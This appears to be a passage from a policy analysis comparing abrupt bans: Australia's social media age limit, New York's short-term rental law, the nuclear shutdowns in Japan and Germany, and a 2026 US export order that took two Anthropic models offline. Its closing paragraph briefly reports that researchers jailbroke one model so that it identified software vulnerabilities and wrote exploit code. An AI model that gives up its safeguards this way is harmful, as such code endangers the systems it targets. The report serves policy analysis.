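The children in eSafety's survey reported using social media about as often as before, with around three in five using it at least daily. Of the 13% who had lost all their accounts, most kept using the restricted platforms without one. Only 3% of the whole sample had lost their accounts and stopped using those platforms. Some children may have switched to other services, as they messaged and played online games more often, and more of them used Pinterest, which the law did not cover. eSafety cautions, however, that children's habits also change for other reasons.

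The survey had no comparison group. All the children were a few months older the second time, and older children use social media more, so the survey may understate the law's effect. But some children may have been less willing to admit having an account once it was against the rules.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) accounted for ageing by comparing adolescents just under 16, whom the law covers, with those just over 16, whom it does not, a method called regression discontinuity. People a few months apart in age should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference in social media use at the 16th birthday would probably be due to the law. The researchers surveyed 408 adolescents before the law and three months after, and found no clear jump at 16 in daily use or hours of use. More than 85% of the under-16s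 were still using restricted platforms.

Their figures leave room for a moderate effect, however. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. A simple difference-in-differences gives

(69 − 78) − (89 − 80) = −18 percentage points.

Chance could account for much of this because each group had so few people, but the study was also too small to detect such an effect reliably at the threshold. Barnes and colleagues had planned for about 450 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% daily use on one side of the threshold and 45% on the other. They could easily have missed a real effect of 10 or 15 percentage points. The method also measures the law's effect only around the age of 16, where face scans are most likely to make mistakes. The law could have a larger effect on 12-year-olds, although daily use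 was stable in the youngest group, aged 12 and 13.

Later data have not made the effect any clearer. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. Stanciuc cites data, published in August, in which teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point. All these estimates have weaknesses, but they all indicate that most under-16s were still using the platforms months after the law took effect. The law probably had little effect on how much they used them.

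### Wellbeing and social pressure

Most children in eSafety's survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities, and 65.4% thought the restrictions had not affected them at all. A few said they felt less connected to friends, and a few felt safer or under less pressure to be online. These answers do not settle whether leaving social media is good for children, because few of them left.

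Even a well-enforced limit might not make much difference on average. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health. These averages could hide serious harm to some children, such as those groomed by strangers or bullied by classmates online. To find out whether the law protects these children, researchers would need to measure those harms directly, with larger samples than any of the 2026 surveys had. The Chinese figures on playing time do not show whether children slept more or did better at school.

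The clearest change in Australia was in what families thought other families were doing. The share of parents who said accounts were common among their child's peers fell from 73.4% to 60.0%, and the share who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. Fewer children thought that those without social media were missing out. Many parents give in on social media because everyone else seems to, which is also why Chinese parents pay for tutoring. If those beliefs keep shifting, use could fall further even if age checks don't improve. But if children keep finding that their friends have accounts, the pressure is likely to return.

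## New York City's short-term rental law

Since September 2023, New York City's Local Law 18 has required booking sites such as Airbnb to check a city database before taking payment for a stay of less than 30 days, and to refuse the booking if the host is not registered. This is a simpler job than the one Australia gave its platforms, which have to judge which users are children. Few hosts could meet the conditions for registering, so the law ended most of a business that had grown in the city for 15 years. The law was late and severe but hardly abrupt, since the city adopted it in January 2022, 20 months before enforcement began.

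### Why earlier bans failed

Most of these rentals had been illegal from the start. Since the late 1960s, city law has allowed home stays of less than 30 days only if a permanent occupant is also there and there are no more than two guests. In 2010 New York State barred short stays in most apartments, but hosts widely defied the ban, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The travel news site Skift reports that Airbnb did not change its listings policies. In 2016 the state also banned advertising many of these rentals, with fines of up to $7,500, according to the Institute for Justice's *Hotel Boss Brags NYC's New Airbnb Ban Will Let Them Charge Higher Prices* (2016).

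These laws put nearly all the risk on hosts, whom the city had to catch one at a time. The local news site Hell Gate reports that from 2017 to 2021 residents filed 11,934 complaints about illegal short stays and the city issued about 15,000 violations, or about 3,000 a year. The city had an estimated 60,000 illegal listings in 2018, and officials could not make the platforms remove any of them. Another city law was due to take effect in February 2019 but never did because of legal challenges.

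### Checking at the point of payment

Under Local Law 18, a host must apply to the Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement and show that they live in the home permanently. During a visit, they must stay in the home, take no more than two guests and leave the interior doors unlocked. The office rejects homes that are rent-regulated, publicly owned or in a building whose owner has put it on a list of prohibited buildings. Approved hosts receive a registration number. According to the law blog Long Island Land Use and Zoning (2023), booking sites must verify this number through the city's electronic system and cannot process a booking without a match. JD Supra lists fines per violation of up to $5,000 for hosts and $1,500 for booking services.

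Earlier laws required the city to prove that a host was breaking the rules, but now hosts must prove that they comply before a guest can pay. The booking sites are a chokepoint, as cloud providers may be for AI. Their fines grow with the number of bookings, so a site that processed 10,000 unregistered stays could owe $15 million. Unlike Australia's platforms, the booking sites don't have to interpret the rules. The NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *Registration Law* explains that the first phase of enforcement focused on the booking sites, which are far fewer than the hosts.

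The city proposed detailed rules in November 2022, took comments until January 2023 and opened applications in March. It postponed enforcement from July to September. Many hosts seem to have waited to see whether Airbnb would win its lawsuit against the law. In Skift's *NYC Enforcement Boss on Short-Term Rental Law*, the head of the city's enforcement office recalls a flood of applications in August 2023, just after a judge dismissed the suit. The long notice was more useful to the platforms and travellers than to hosts. The platforms had to connect to the city's system, and Airbnb planned to cancel unregistered hosts' reservations only from 2 December.

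### What happened to the listings

Short-stay listings fell from about 13,500 in August 2023 to under 3,000 in December, according to data from the research firm AirDNA in Travel Weekly's *Airbnb crackdown is a windfall for New York City hotels*. The city's *New Report Sheds Fresh Light* cites a bigger fall, from 38,000 listings on one site in early 2023 to 3,000 registrations in 2025, but the 38,000 probably includes listings for longer stays, which were always legal.

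The number of nights guests spent in Airbnbs fell less than the number of listings. Guests spent 2.88 million nights in New York Airbnbs in the first year of enforcement, down 56% from 6.56 million the year before, according to *Special Interests vs. the Public Interest* (Salinger, Latham and colleagues, 2024), a consultants' report that Airbnb commissioned. Some of the remaining nights were in hotels that use Airbnb or in rentals of 30 days or more.

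The city approved 40% of the applications it received in the year to June 2025. By September 2026 it had 3,522 active registrations (Karp, 2026, *Three years after Local Law 18 launch*). Among applicants refused for not correcting their applications, 74% had failed to prove that they lived in the home, according to the city's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host Legal Short-Term Rentals*. The city says the law prevents only rentals that were already illegal and so is not a ban. That describes the rules correctly, but hosts had rented openly for years, and for them the change was as large as a new ban.

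The best account of where the banned listings went is *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?*, an independent newsletter analysis by datastream that names no sponsor. By January 2024, 44% of them had left Airbnb and 42% had switched to a minimum stay of 30 nights. A further 7% offered a private room instead of a whole home, and 7% still took short stays, some of them legally because they were in hotel-type buildings.

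In *New York City Steps Up Enforcement of Illegal Short-Term Rental Activity*, the city reported that about 20% of registered listings were breaking the rules by advertising entire homes or taking more than two guests. The database shows whether a registration is valid, but not whether the host is present during a stay. The city sent warnings to about 500 hosts and had revoked 17 registrations by mid-2026, all for false statements in applications.

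Hosts can avoid the check by finding guests through an advertisement or a small site that ignores the law, and taking payment directly. BiggerPockets' *Airbnb Bans Only Make Tourism More Expensive. Just Ask New York*, written for property investors, cites a report in The Guardian of a growing black market, but nobody has a reliable count. These hosts lack the customers, reviews and payment protection of a large platform, so this market is probably much smaller than the old one.

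Some of the business moved to New Jersey. Airbnb activity in Jersey City and Newark has risen by 241% since enforcement began, and datastream estimates that this brings New Jersey hosts roughly $45 million a year in extra income. New York's banned listings had earned about $290 million a year, so at most a sixth of that money moved to New Jersey, and some of the growth there would have happened anyway. Short-term rentals are harder to relocate than Bitcoin mining because visitors to Manhattan have reason to stay nearby, while miners could do the same work in Kazakhstan.

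### Little effect on rents

Supporters said the law would ease rents by returning homes to residents. datastream used difference-in-differences to compare neighbourhoods that had many short-stay listings for whole homes with neighbourhoods in the same borough that had few. The analysis uses asking rents from two property sites up to 2026 and allows for new construction. It estimates that the law saved a typical renter $52 a year. The margin of error runs from a $175 saving to a $71 increase, so the law may have had no effect, and even the largest saving in that range is less than $15 a month.

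This method can miss a benefit that spreads across the city. If an apartment returns to the market in Midtown and its new tenant would otherwise have rented in Queens, rents ease slightly in both places and the comparison removes the shared part. But the number of homes involved was too small for a large effect. If all the listings that left Airbnb became ordinary rentals, the gain would be about

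13,000 × 0.44 ≈ 5,700 homes,

or two and a half months of the city's usual construction of 28,000 homes a year. City officials prefer to compare the number with the roughly 40,000 apartments that are vacant, which makes it look more important. But a returned apartment adds to the vacancies only until someone moves in.

The true gain was probably lower than 5,700. Salinger and colleagues argue that over 80% of Airbnb's listings could have earned more from long-term tenants, so their hosts must have had other reasons to prefer short stays. Some hosts, for instance, let their own homes while travelling. This means that many of the homes were never likely to reach the long-term market. Airbnb's consultants also use the argument as evidence that hosts lost income they could not easily replace.

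Earlier estimates had raised expectations of how many homes regulation would return to the housing market. McGill University's Urban Politics and Governance research group forecast that an earlier set of city regulations, if strongly enforced, would cut listings by 46% and return 8,700 homes. Local Law 18 cut short-stay listings much further, yet even the generous estimate of 5,700 homes returned is below that forecast. In testimony published by the New York State Senate (2025), state legislators cited a McGill estimate that short stays had removed 67,100 homes from the market, although the city's estimate for 2018 was at most 18,000.

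Airbnb announced after four months that the law had not increased the supply of rental apartments, but it was too soon to tell. It later publicised, in *New report finds NYC's short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs*, a report finding that vacancy rates have not changed and rents have kept rising. Rents could have kept rising even if the law had helped, because they depend on many other things. A ban may have done more in Irvine, California, where a study in *Real Estate Economics* found that rents fell by about 3% in the roughly two years after the city banned short stays.

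### A larger effect on hotel prices

The evidence of an effect on hotels is stronger. Clemson University's *Two Ph.D. students published* (2025) summarises a study in the *European Journal of Political Economy* that found the law raised average room rates by $14 to $19 a night over the following 18 months. Occupancy hardly contributed to the hotels' gains.

This is a much smaller effect than a simple comparison would suggest. The Washington Examiner's *How NYC hotels use regulations to block Airbnb competition*, an opinion column, reports that New York's average rate rose from $225 to $290 in a year and a half, while the average in other American cities rose from $162 to $170. The difference-in-differences is

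(290 − 225) − (170 − 162) = $57,

about three to four times the study's estimate. Other things were pushing up New York's prices. The city was housing asylum seekers in about 15,750 hotel rooms in mid-2024, and it had made new hotels harder to build, according to Reason (2025). Hotel owners blame their own rising costs.

Salinger and colleagues, writing for Airbnb, took their 14.4% figure for the law's effect on rates from an early draft of the academic study. The published estimate is lower, at 6% to 8% of the $225 starting rate.

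The study's estimate that hotels earned an extra $2.1 to $2.9 billion over the 18 months is harder to accept. An extra $14 to $19 a night would add up to that much only if hotels filled about 275,000 rooms every night, an average of 205 in each of the city's 1,339 hotels. The hotels that took in asylum seekers provided an average of only 100 rooms each. The property firm JLL had forecast a gain of $380 million for 2024, according to Skift's *NYC Hotels Stand to Gain From Short-Term Rental Crackdown. Here's How Much*. Hotels clearly gained, but probably by less than $2 billion.

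### Quieter buildings

The law's other aim was to free residents from disruptive tourists. A 2025 Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, described this problem as largely resolved. Gale Brewer, a council member whose office had often received complaints about partying guests, said she "never heard another word about that" after the law passed.

But short stays may not have made the average building noisier. *Noisebnb*, by Gorkem Turgut Ozer and colleagues, compared parts of New York that Airbnb reached at different times and found that residential noise complaints fell after it arrived. They fell by 5.1%, or 7,845 a year, in data from 2007 to 2019, according to Ozer's university (UNH, 2024). The researchers think this is because short-stay apartments often stand empty. Another reason may be that tourists are less likely than permanent residents to complain about the neighbours.

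Complaints rose where rentals housed larger groups. Local Law 18 addresses these cases directly by limiting rentals to two guests and requiring the host to be present. The law has therefore probably spared some buildings a serious nuisance without making the city much quieter overall.

### Gains for hotels, losses for small hosts

Large landlords gained from the law, as did hotels and the neighbours of party apartments. Landlords can use the list of prohibited buildings to stop tenants from subletting to tourists, whereas previously they had to discover each sublet. The list had more than 21,000 buildings by 2025.

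Visitors now pay more and have less choice of where to stay. Before the law, 53% of Airbnb listings were outside Manhattan, compared with 18% of hotels. Salinger and colleagues estimate that visitors who stayed away would have spent $638 million in local businesses in the first year. They assume that about 70% of the lost Airbnb nights were trips nobody took, while JLL expected hotels to gain 2.2 million nights. The academic study's finding on occupancy suggests that JLL was too optimistic, but some of the missing visitors went to New Jersey and could still spend money in New York.

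After cleaning costs and some taxes, hosts lost $197 million in the first year, or about $7,900 per lost listing, according to the same report. In 2026 Airbnb claimed that the law costs each homeowner $16,000 a year, about twice as much. Either amount was a large loss for poorer hosts. According to datastream, a lost listing had earned about two months of the local median income in the richest fifth of postal areas and almost six months in the poorest fifth. Southeast Queens, where many hosts rented spare floors of their houses to travellers using the nearby airport, had more than twice as many short-stay listings per home as central Manhattan.

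A July 2026 report by the Pratt Center for Community Development seems to contradict this. The report, which the city promoted in *New Research Supports New York City's Short-Term Rental Laws*, concluded that the law mainly benefits homeowners in low- and moderate-income areas, at the expense of investors. But it is describing the people who can still host legally, most of whom own small houses outside Manhattan and now have much less competition. Other homeowners, who may live on the same street, cannot register because they let a separate floor or leave while guests are there, and they have lost the income.

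### Attempts to loosen the law

Airbnb backs a City Council proposal to let owners of one- and two-family houses rent them out while away, take four guests instead of two, and lock interior doors. In *Homes, Not Hotels*, a Community Service Society report, Stein, Mironova and colleagues (2025) object that rentals without a resident host would make such houses more expensive to buy. That risk comes mainly from letting hosts be absent, since investors could then buy houses just to rent them to tourists. Allowing locks on bedroom doors would carry much less risk.

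Airbnb's political committee spent more than $3.6 million between February and June 2025, including over $400,000 on advertisements against Zohran Mamdani, who still became mayor. On the other side of the dispute, the hotel workers' union has spent nearly $2 million on local elections. The city's hotel association takes credit for getting the law passed, and the higher room rates give its members more reason to defend it.

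In March 2026 Airbnb asked for a two-month pause so that residents could host visitors to the football World Cup, but the relevant Council chairs refused. Mamdani's administration has since sued a landlord over illegal short stays, according to the City of New York. In September 2026 Airbnb was still asking the Council to change the law.

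## Nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Four days later Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors, and by May 2012 Japan had none running. Every owner complied because nobody can move or hide a nuclear plant, whereas Bitcoin miners could ship their machines out of China and some New York hosts could take bookings in private. Both countries still needed electricity, and the main costs of the shutdowns came from what replaced the reactors.

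### Why both states acted so fast

By 15 March, the politics around German reactors had changed, although the reactors were no more dangerous than they had been a week earlier. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trace German opposition to nuclear power back to protests in the 1970s and the fallout from the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 negotiated a plan to close every reactor by 2022. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government postponed the last closure to the 2030s.

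That unpopular decision was only months old when the accident happened. About 250,000 people joined protests, and Merkel's party was less than two weeks from an election in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for decades. The government took eight older reactors offline for testing. By May it had decided never to restart them and to close the other nine by 2022. It could move quickly because it was largely restoring a plan it had abandoned the year before.

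Japan's reactors went offline one by one, some of them a year after the accident, without a general shutdown order from the government. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident local leaders would not accept restarts without new proof of safety. Two reactors at the Ōi plant ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but otherwise the fleet stayed idle until August 2015.

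An accident creates the will to act without showing which other plants are dangerous. Proposals to wait for an accident before regulating AI have the same problem. Japan dealt with this uncertainty by suspending reactor operation. In 2012 it replaced its nuclear regulator, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and in 2013 the new regulator issued stricter rules. A reactor can restart if its owner shows that it meets them. Germany also began by suspending reactors, but it made the suspension permanent before anyone could learn much from the safety tests.

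Germany's approach gave owners and grid operators more certainty than Japan's. After the first eight closures, they knew years in advance when each of the remaining reactors would close. Japanese owners had to maintain idle plants without knowing when or whether they could restart them.

### Higher bills and deaths from cold in Japan

Nuclear power had supplied more than 30% of Japan's electricity. To replace it, power companies imported more fuel and brought old coal, gas and oil plants back into use. The fossil share of generation rose from 62% to 88% in four years. The economy ministry estimated that replacing nuclear power cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65% of GDP.

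Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, tested whether the resulting rise in electricity prices increased deaths. They used monthly data on deaths, temperatures and household electricity spending in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Each region had a single electricity company whose prices the government regulated. Before the accident, prices rose and fell together across regions. Afterwards, prices rose most where companies had relied heavily on reactors or replaced them with expensive fuel. By the end of 2014, prices had risen 38% in the Tokyo region but only 15% in Chugoku, which had got 3% of its electricity from nuclear power.

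Neidell and colleagues found that a 10% rise in electricity prices reduced household electricity use by about 3%, after a two-month delay because people learn the price from their bills. They also estimated that an hour below freezing raised the death rate by 0.028% compared with an hour at 15–19°C. A 10% price rise accounted for about a third of that effect, or 0.01 percentage points. Prices made no clear difference to deaths at milder temperatures, which suggests that people were dying because they heated their homes less. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. The extra deaths were mainly from cardiovascular disease.

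The study attributes 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities to higher prices between 2011 and 2014. The cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be

1,280 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 4,600,

which Neidell and colleagues give as "over 4,500". This assumes that people in small towns respond to prices and cold as people in big cities do. The result for the cities survived the exclusion of northern Japan, where more homes burn kerosene or gas.

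The shutdown probably did not cause all of these deaths, because electricity prices would have risen somewhat anyway. Okinawa had no nuclear power, yet its prices rose by 14% as fuel became more expensive. If prices everywhere would have risen by that much without the shutdown, it caused only 24 percentage points of Tokyo's 38% increase, and a similar adjustment would cut the rise in Kansai, the region around Osaka, by almost half. The national death toll would then be between 2,300 and 3,000. That adjustment may be too large, since Okinawa burned fossil fuels for nearly all its power, so fuel prices affected it more than other regions. The study also leaves out any deaths from the extra air pollution.

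Neidell and colleagues compare their estimate with deaths from the accident itself, citing a projected 130 from radiation and a count of 1,232 from the evacuation. But the shutdown's benefit was a lower chance of another accident, since it could not have prevented the one that had already happened.

### Coal in place of nuclear power in Germany

In the 2022 version of their study, Jarvis and colleagues estimate that Germany's phase-out cost society €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. In *Out of phase* (2022), Deschenes explains that coal and net electricity imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power through 2019.

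To estimate what would have happened without the phase-out, Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine learning model on hourly data to predict each power plant's output from electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and the plant's characteristics. They ran the model once for Germany as it was and once with the closed reactors still supplying power, which left less for other plants to produce. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out. They modelled plants individually because a tonne of soot does more harm near a city than in open country.

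The 2020 working paper gives the most detail on the replacement power, though only up to 2017. Nuclear output was lower by 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and lignite, a dirtier kind of coal, replaced most of the rest. Germany was a net exporter of electricity throughout these years, so the change in net imports largely means that it exported less than it otherwise would have. Some of the replacement power may have come from reactors in neighbouring countries, in which case part of the accident risk only moved across a border.

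The type of harm is more certain than its size. The working paper had put the total cost at $12 billion a year, a figure that still circulates. It estimated the damage from air pollution at $8.7 billion using power plants' reported emissions, but only $4.3 billion using air monitors near the plants. The $8.7 billion estimate falls to $3.3 billion if one values a life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million.

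Faster growth in renewables offset only a small part of the phase-out's cost, according to a test by Jarvis and colleagues. They addressed the common objection that the phase-out also encouraged Germany to build more wind and solar power by assuming that Germany would otherwise have produced 30 TWh less renewable electricity a year by 2017. This reduced their cost estimate from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

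Estimates that cover the later closures are larger but less reliable. In *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) calculate that without the shutdowns, fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6% of Germany's electricity in 2023 instead of 46.9%. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, attributes 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 24,000 premature deaths to the phase-out up to March 2026. Its carbon dioxide figure averages about 63 million tonnes a year, compared with 36 million in the working paper, although more reactors had closed by the end of WePlanet's period.

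Despite these costs, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but cannot trace an individual death from air pollution to a particular power plant.

### How likely an accident would have to be

Supporters of the shutdowns can reply that these studies measure the shutdowns' costs but cannot observe the accidents they may have prevented. In the working paper, Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to have been worth it, assuming that it reduced nuclear production for 21 years. At $12 billion a year, the total cost is about $250 billion. The highest estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident is about $750 billion, so the phase-out would break even if it removed a one-in-three chance of such an accident.

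The published cost range of €3 to €8 billion a year gives a lower threshold. Over 21 years, it comes to €63 to €168 billion, or roughly $69 to $185 billion at $1.10 to the euro. The table shows the break-even probability of an accident over that period, using the low and high estimates of Fukushima's cost.

| Annual cost of the phase-out | If an accident costs $330 billion | If an accident costs $750 billion |
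|---|---|---|
| €3 billion | 21% | 9% |
| €8 billion | 56% | 25% |

The actual risk was probably much smaller. The working paper cites an estimate that the world's reactors together have a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. At the high end this is about 1.15% a year. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its risk over 21 years would be at most

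1.15% × 21 × 0.04 ≈ 1%.

At the low end it would be 0.4%. Even the lowest threshold in the table is about nine times the higher of these figures. If the risk was 1%, the phase-out would break even only if an accident cost around $7 trillion, well over Germany's annual economic output.

Germany's phase-out was therefore probably not worth its cost, but this conclusion is less certain than it looks. The accident rate is estimated from very few events. Wind carried most of Fukushima's fallout out to sea, and the same release in the middle of Europe could do more damage. If an accident was five times as likely and twice as costly as assumed here, the phase-out would roughly break even at the low estimate of its cost. People may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as they do when they buy insurance.

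The case for Japan's shutdown is stronger than the case for Germany's. Four years of replacement power at 3.1 trillion yen a year cost about 12.4 trillion yen, while estimates of the cost of the Fukushima accident run from 35 to 80 trillion. Leaving aside the deaths from cold, the shutdown would have broken even if it removed a 16% to 35% chance of a second such accident in those four years. Japan had suffered one in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power, which suggests a chance of around 9%. A single accident is weak evidence for that estimate, but the gap between the estimated and break-even chances is much narrower than in Germany. Japan's reactors also faced earthquakes and tsunamis that German ones did not.

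A suspension also gives regulators time to find out which plants are unsafe. According to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), it emerged in January 2026 that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake-resistance data for its Hamaoka plant. Averages across the world's reactors would not have revealed this. The deception came to light while Hamaoka's reactors were off, as they had been since 2011. However, other plants could have restarted sooner, and each year of delay added to fuel costs.

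### Owners, compensation and lost skills

German nuclear plants' operating profits fell by $1.6 billion a year, or 35%, according to the working paper. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned coal plants, but these offset only part of the loss. Profits at all of Germany's coal and lignite plants rose by $0.7 billion, and the four companies did not own all of them. These figures don't support the argument in Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* that the companies lost little because of their coal plants.

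The speed of the decision also created legal problems. A court in Hesse ruled that the order to shut the Biblis plant in March 2011 was unlawful, partly because officials had not given its owner, RWE, a proper hearing. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but said the owners were entitled to compensation for some of the electricity they could no longer sell, and for investments they had made because the government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the four companies about €2.4 billion, but people exposed to the extra pollution received no compensation. The payment was less than the low estimate of what the phase-out cost society in a single year.

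Skills are harder to replace than lost income. Siemens, which had built Germany's reactors, announced in September 2011 that it was leaving the nuclear business. Germany had probably already lost some of its expertise in building reactors, since its newest reactor dated from 1989. In Japan, a person who joined the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in the summer of 2012 could have worked there for 13 years without operating a running reactor.

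### Both countries in 2026

Fifteen of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident have restarted, and owners have permanently retired more than 20. Nuclear plants generated 101 TWh in 2025, about a third of their output in 2010. Power Technology's *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026) gives a forecast of 123 TWh for 2035, less than half the 2010 level.

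Japan's government now wants more nuclear power, partly to supply AI data centres. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which also owns Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, after almost 14 years. But in November it postponed the restart of a second reactor there because of a construction problem (Paraskova 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). In September Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart two Hamaoka reactors. Its president and chairman also resigned.

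Storage for spent fuel is another constraint. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that the cooling pools at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will be full in five years, and that Japan has no workable plan for permanent disposal. The government announced in July that it wanted to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s, but power companies are hesitant to build the replacements, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung*.

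Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis. The far-right AfD proposed restarting nuclear power in March 2026, but veterans of the anti-nuclear movement firmly oppose it, according to a June 2026 report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. That month a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts told the government that reactivation was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*). Reactivation gets harder every year as the old plants are dismantled. New plants are not a quick alternative. n-tv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reports that experts in Germany's economy ministry doubt that small modular reactors, which supporters promote as a cheap option, are ready for the market.

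## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users could reach the models only through Anthropic and a few cloud companies, so the order was as impossible to evade as Germany's reactor shutdown had been for the reactors' owners. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, which made this shutdown far shorter than Germany's or Japan's.

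### From a voluntary scheme to a shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking and held it back from wide release. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of the models' hacking ability to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models".

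The order also included a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer was narrower than it seemed, because it limited only what agencies could do under that section, and a later clause preserved all the powers they already had under other laws.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

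The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The worldwide shutdown may have been intentional. According to a reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the company would not be able to keep the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

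On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Export law applied to a hosted model

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for stopping sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers. They often precede a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedentedly broad because it named no buyer and covered every foreigner in the world.

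Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

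Both grounds depend on treating the use of a model as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, but the model never leaves the server. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department's export bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The order is easier to defend if the export is the model's output, since a program that breaks into a computer is dangerous wherever the model that wrote it is running. Even then, the regulation on military intelligence applies only to certain countries, and Canada, whose citizens the order covered, is not one of them.

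The department's procedure was also open to challenge. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. In July the head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that is-informed letters do not need interagency review. His answer addressed the rules for such letters but did not explain why the department could skip the Act's process for emerging technologies.

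Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, has Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and to suspend it in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that ground lost to competitors "cannot be regained after the fact". The government withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to cancel or suspend. A short order can therefore take effect and be withdrawn before a court rules on whether it is legal, and the department can use the same legal theory again.

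### A narrow flaw in a powerful model

Lutnick's letter said that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. The immediate cause of the order was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, known in the industry as a jailbreak, and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

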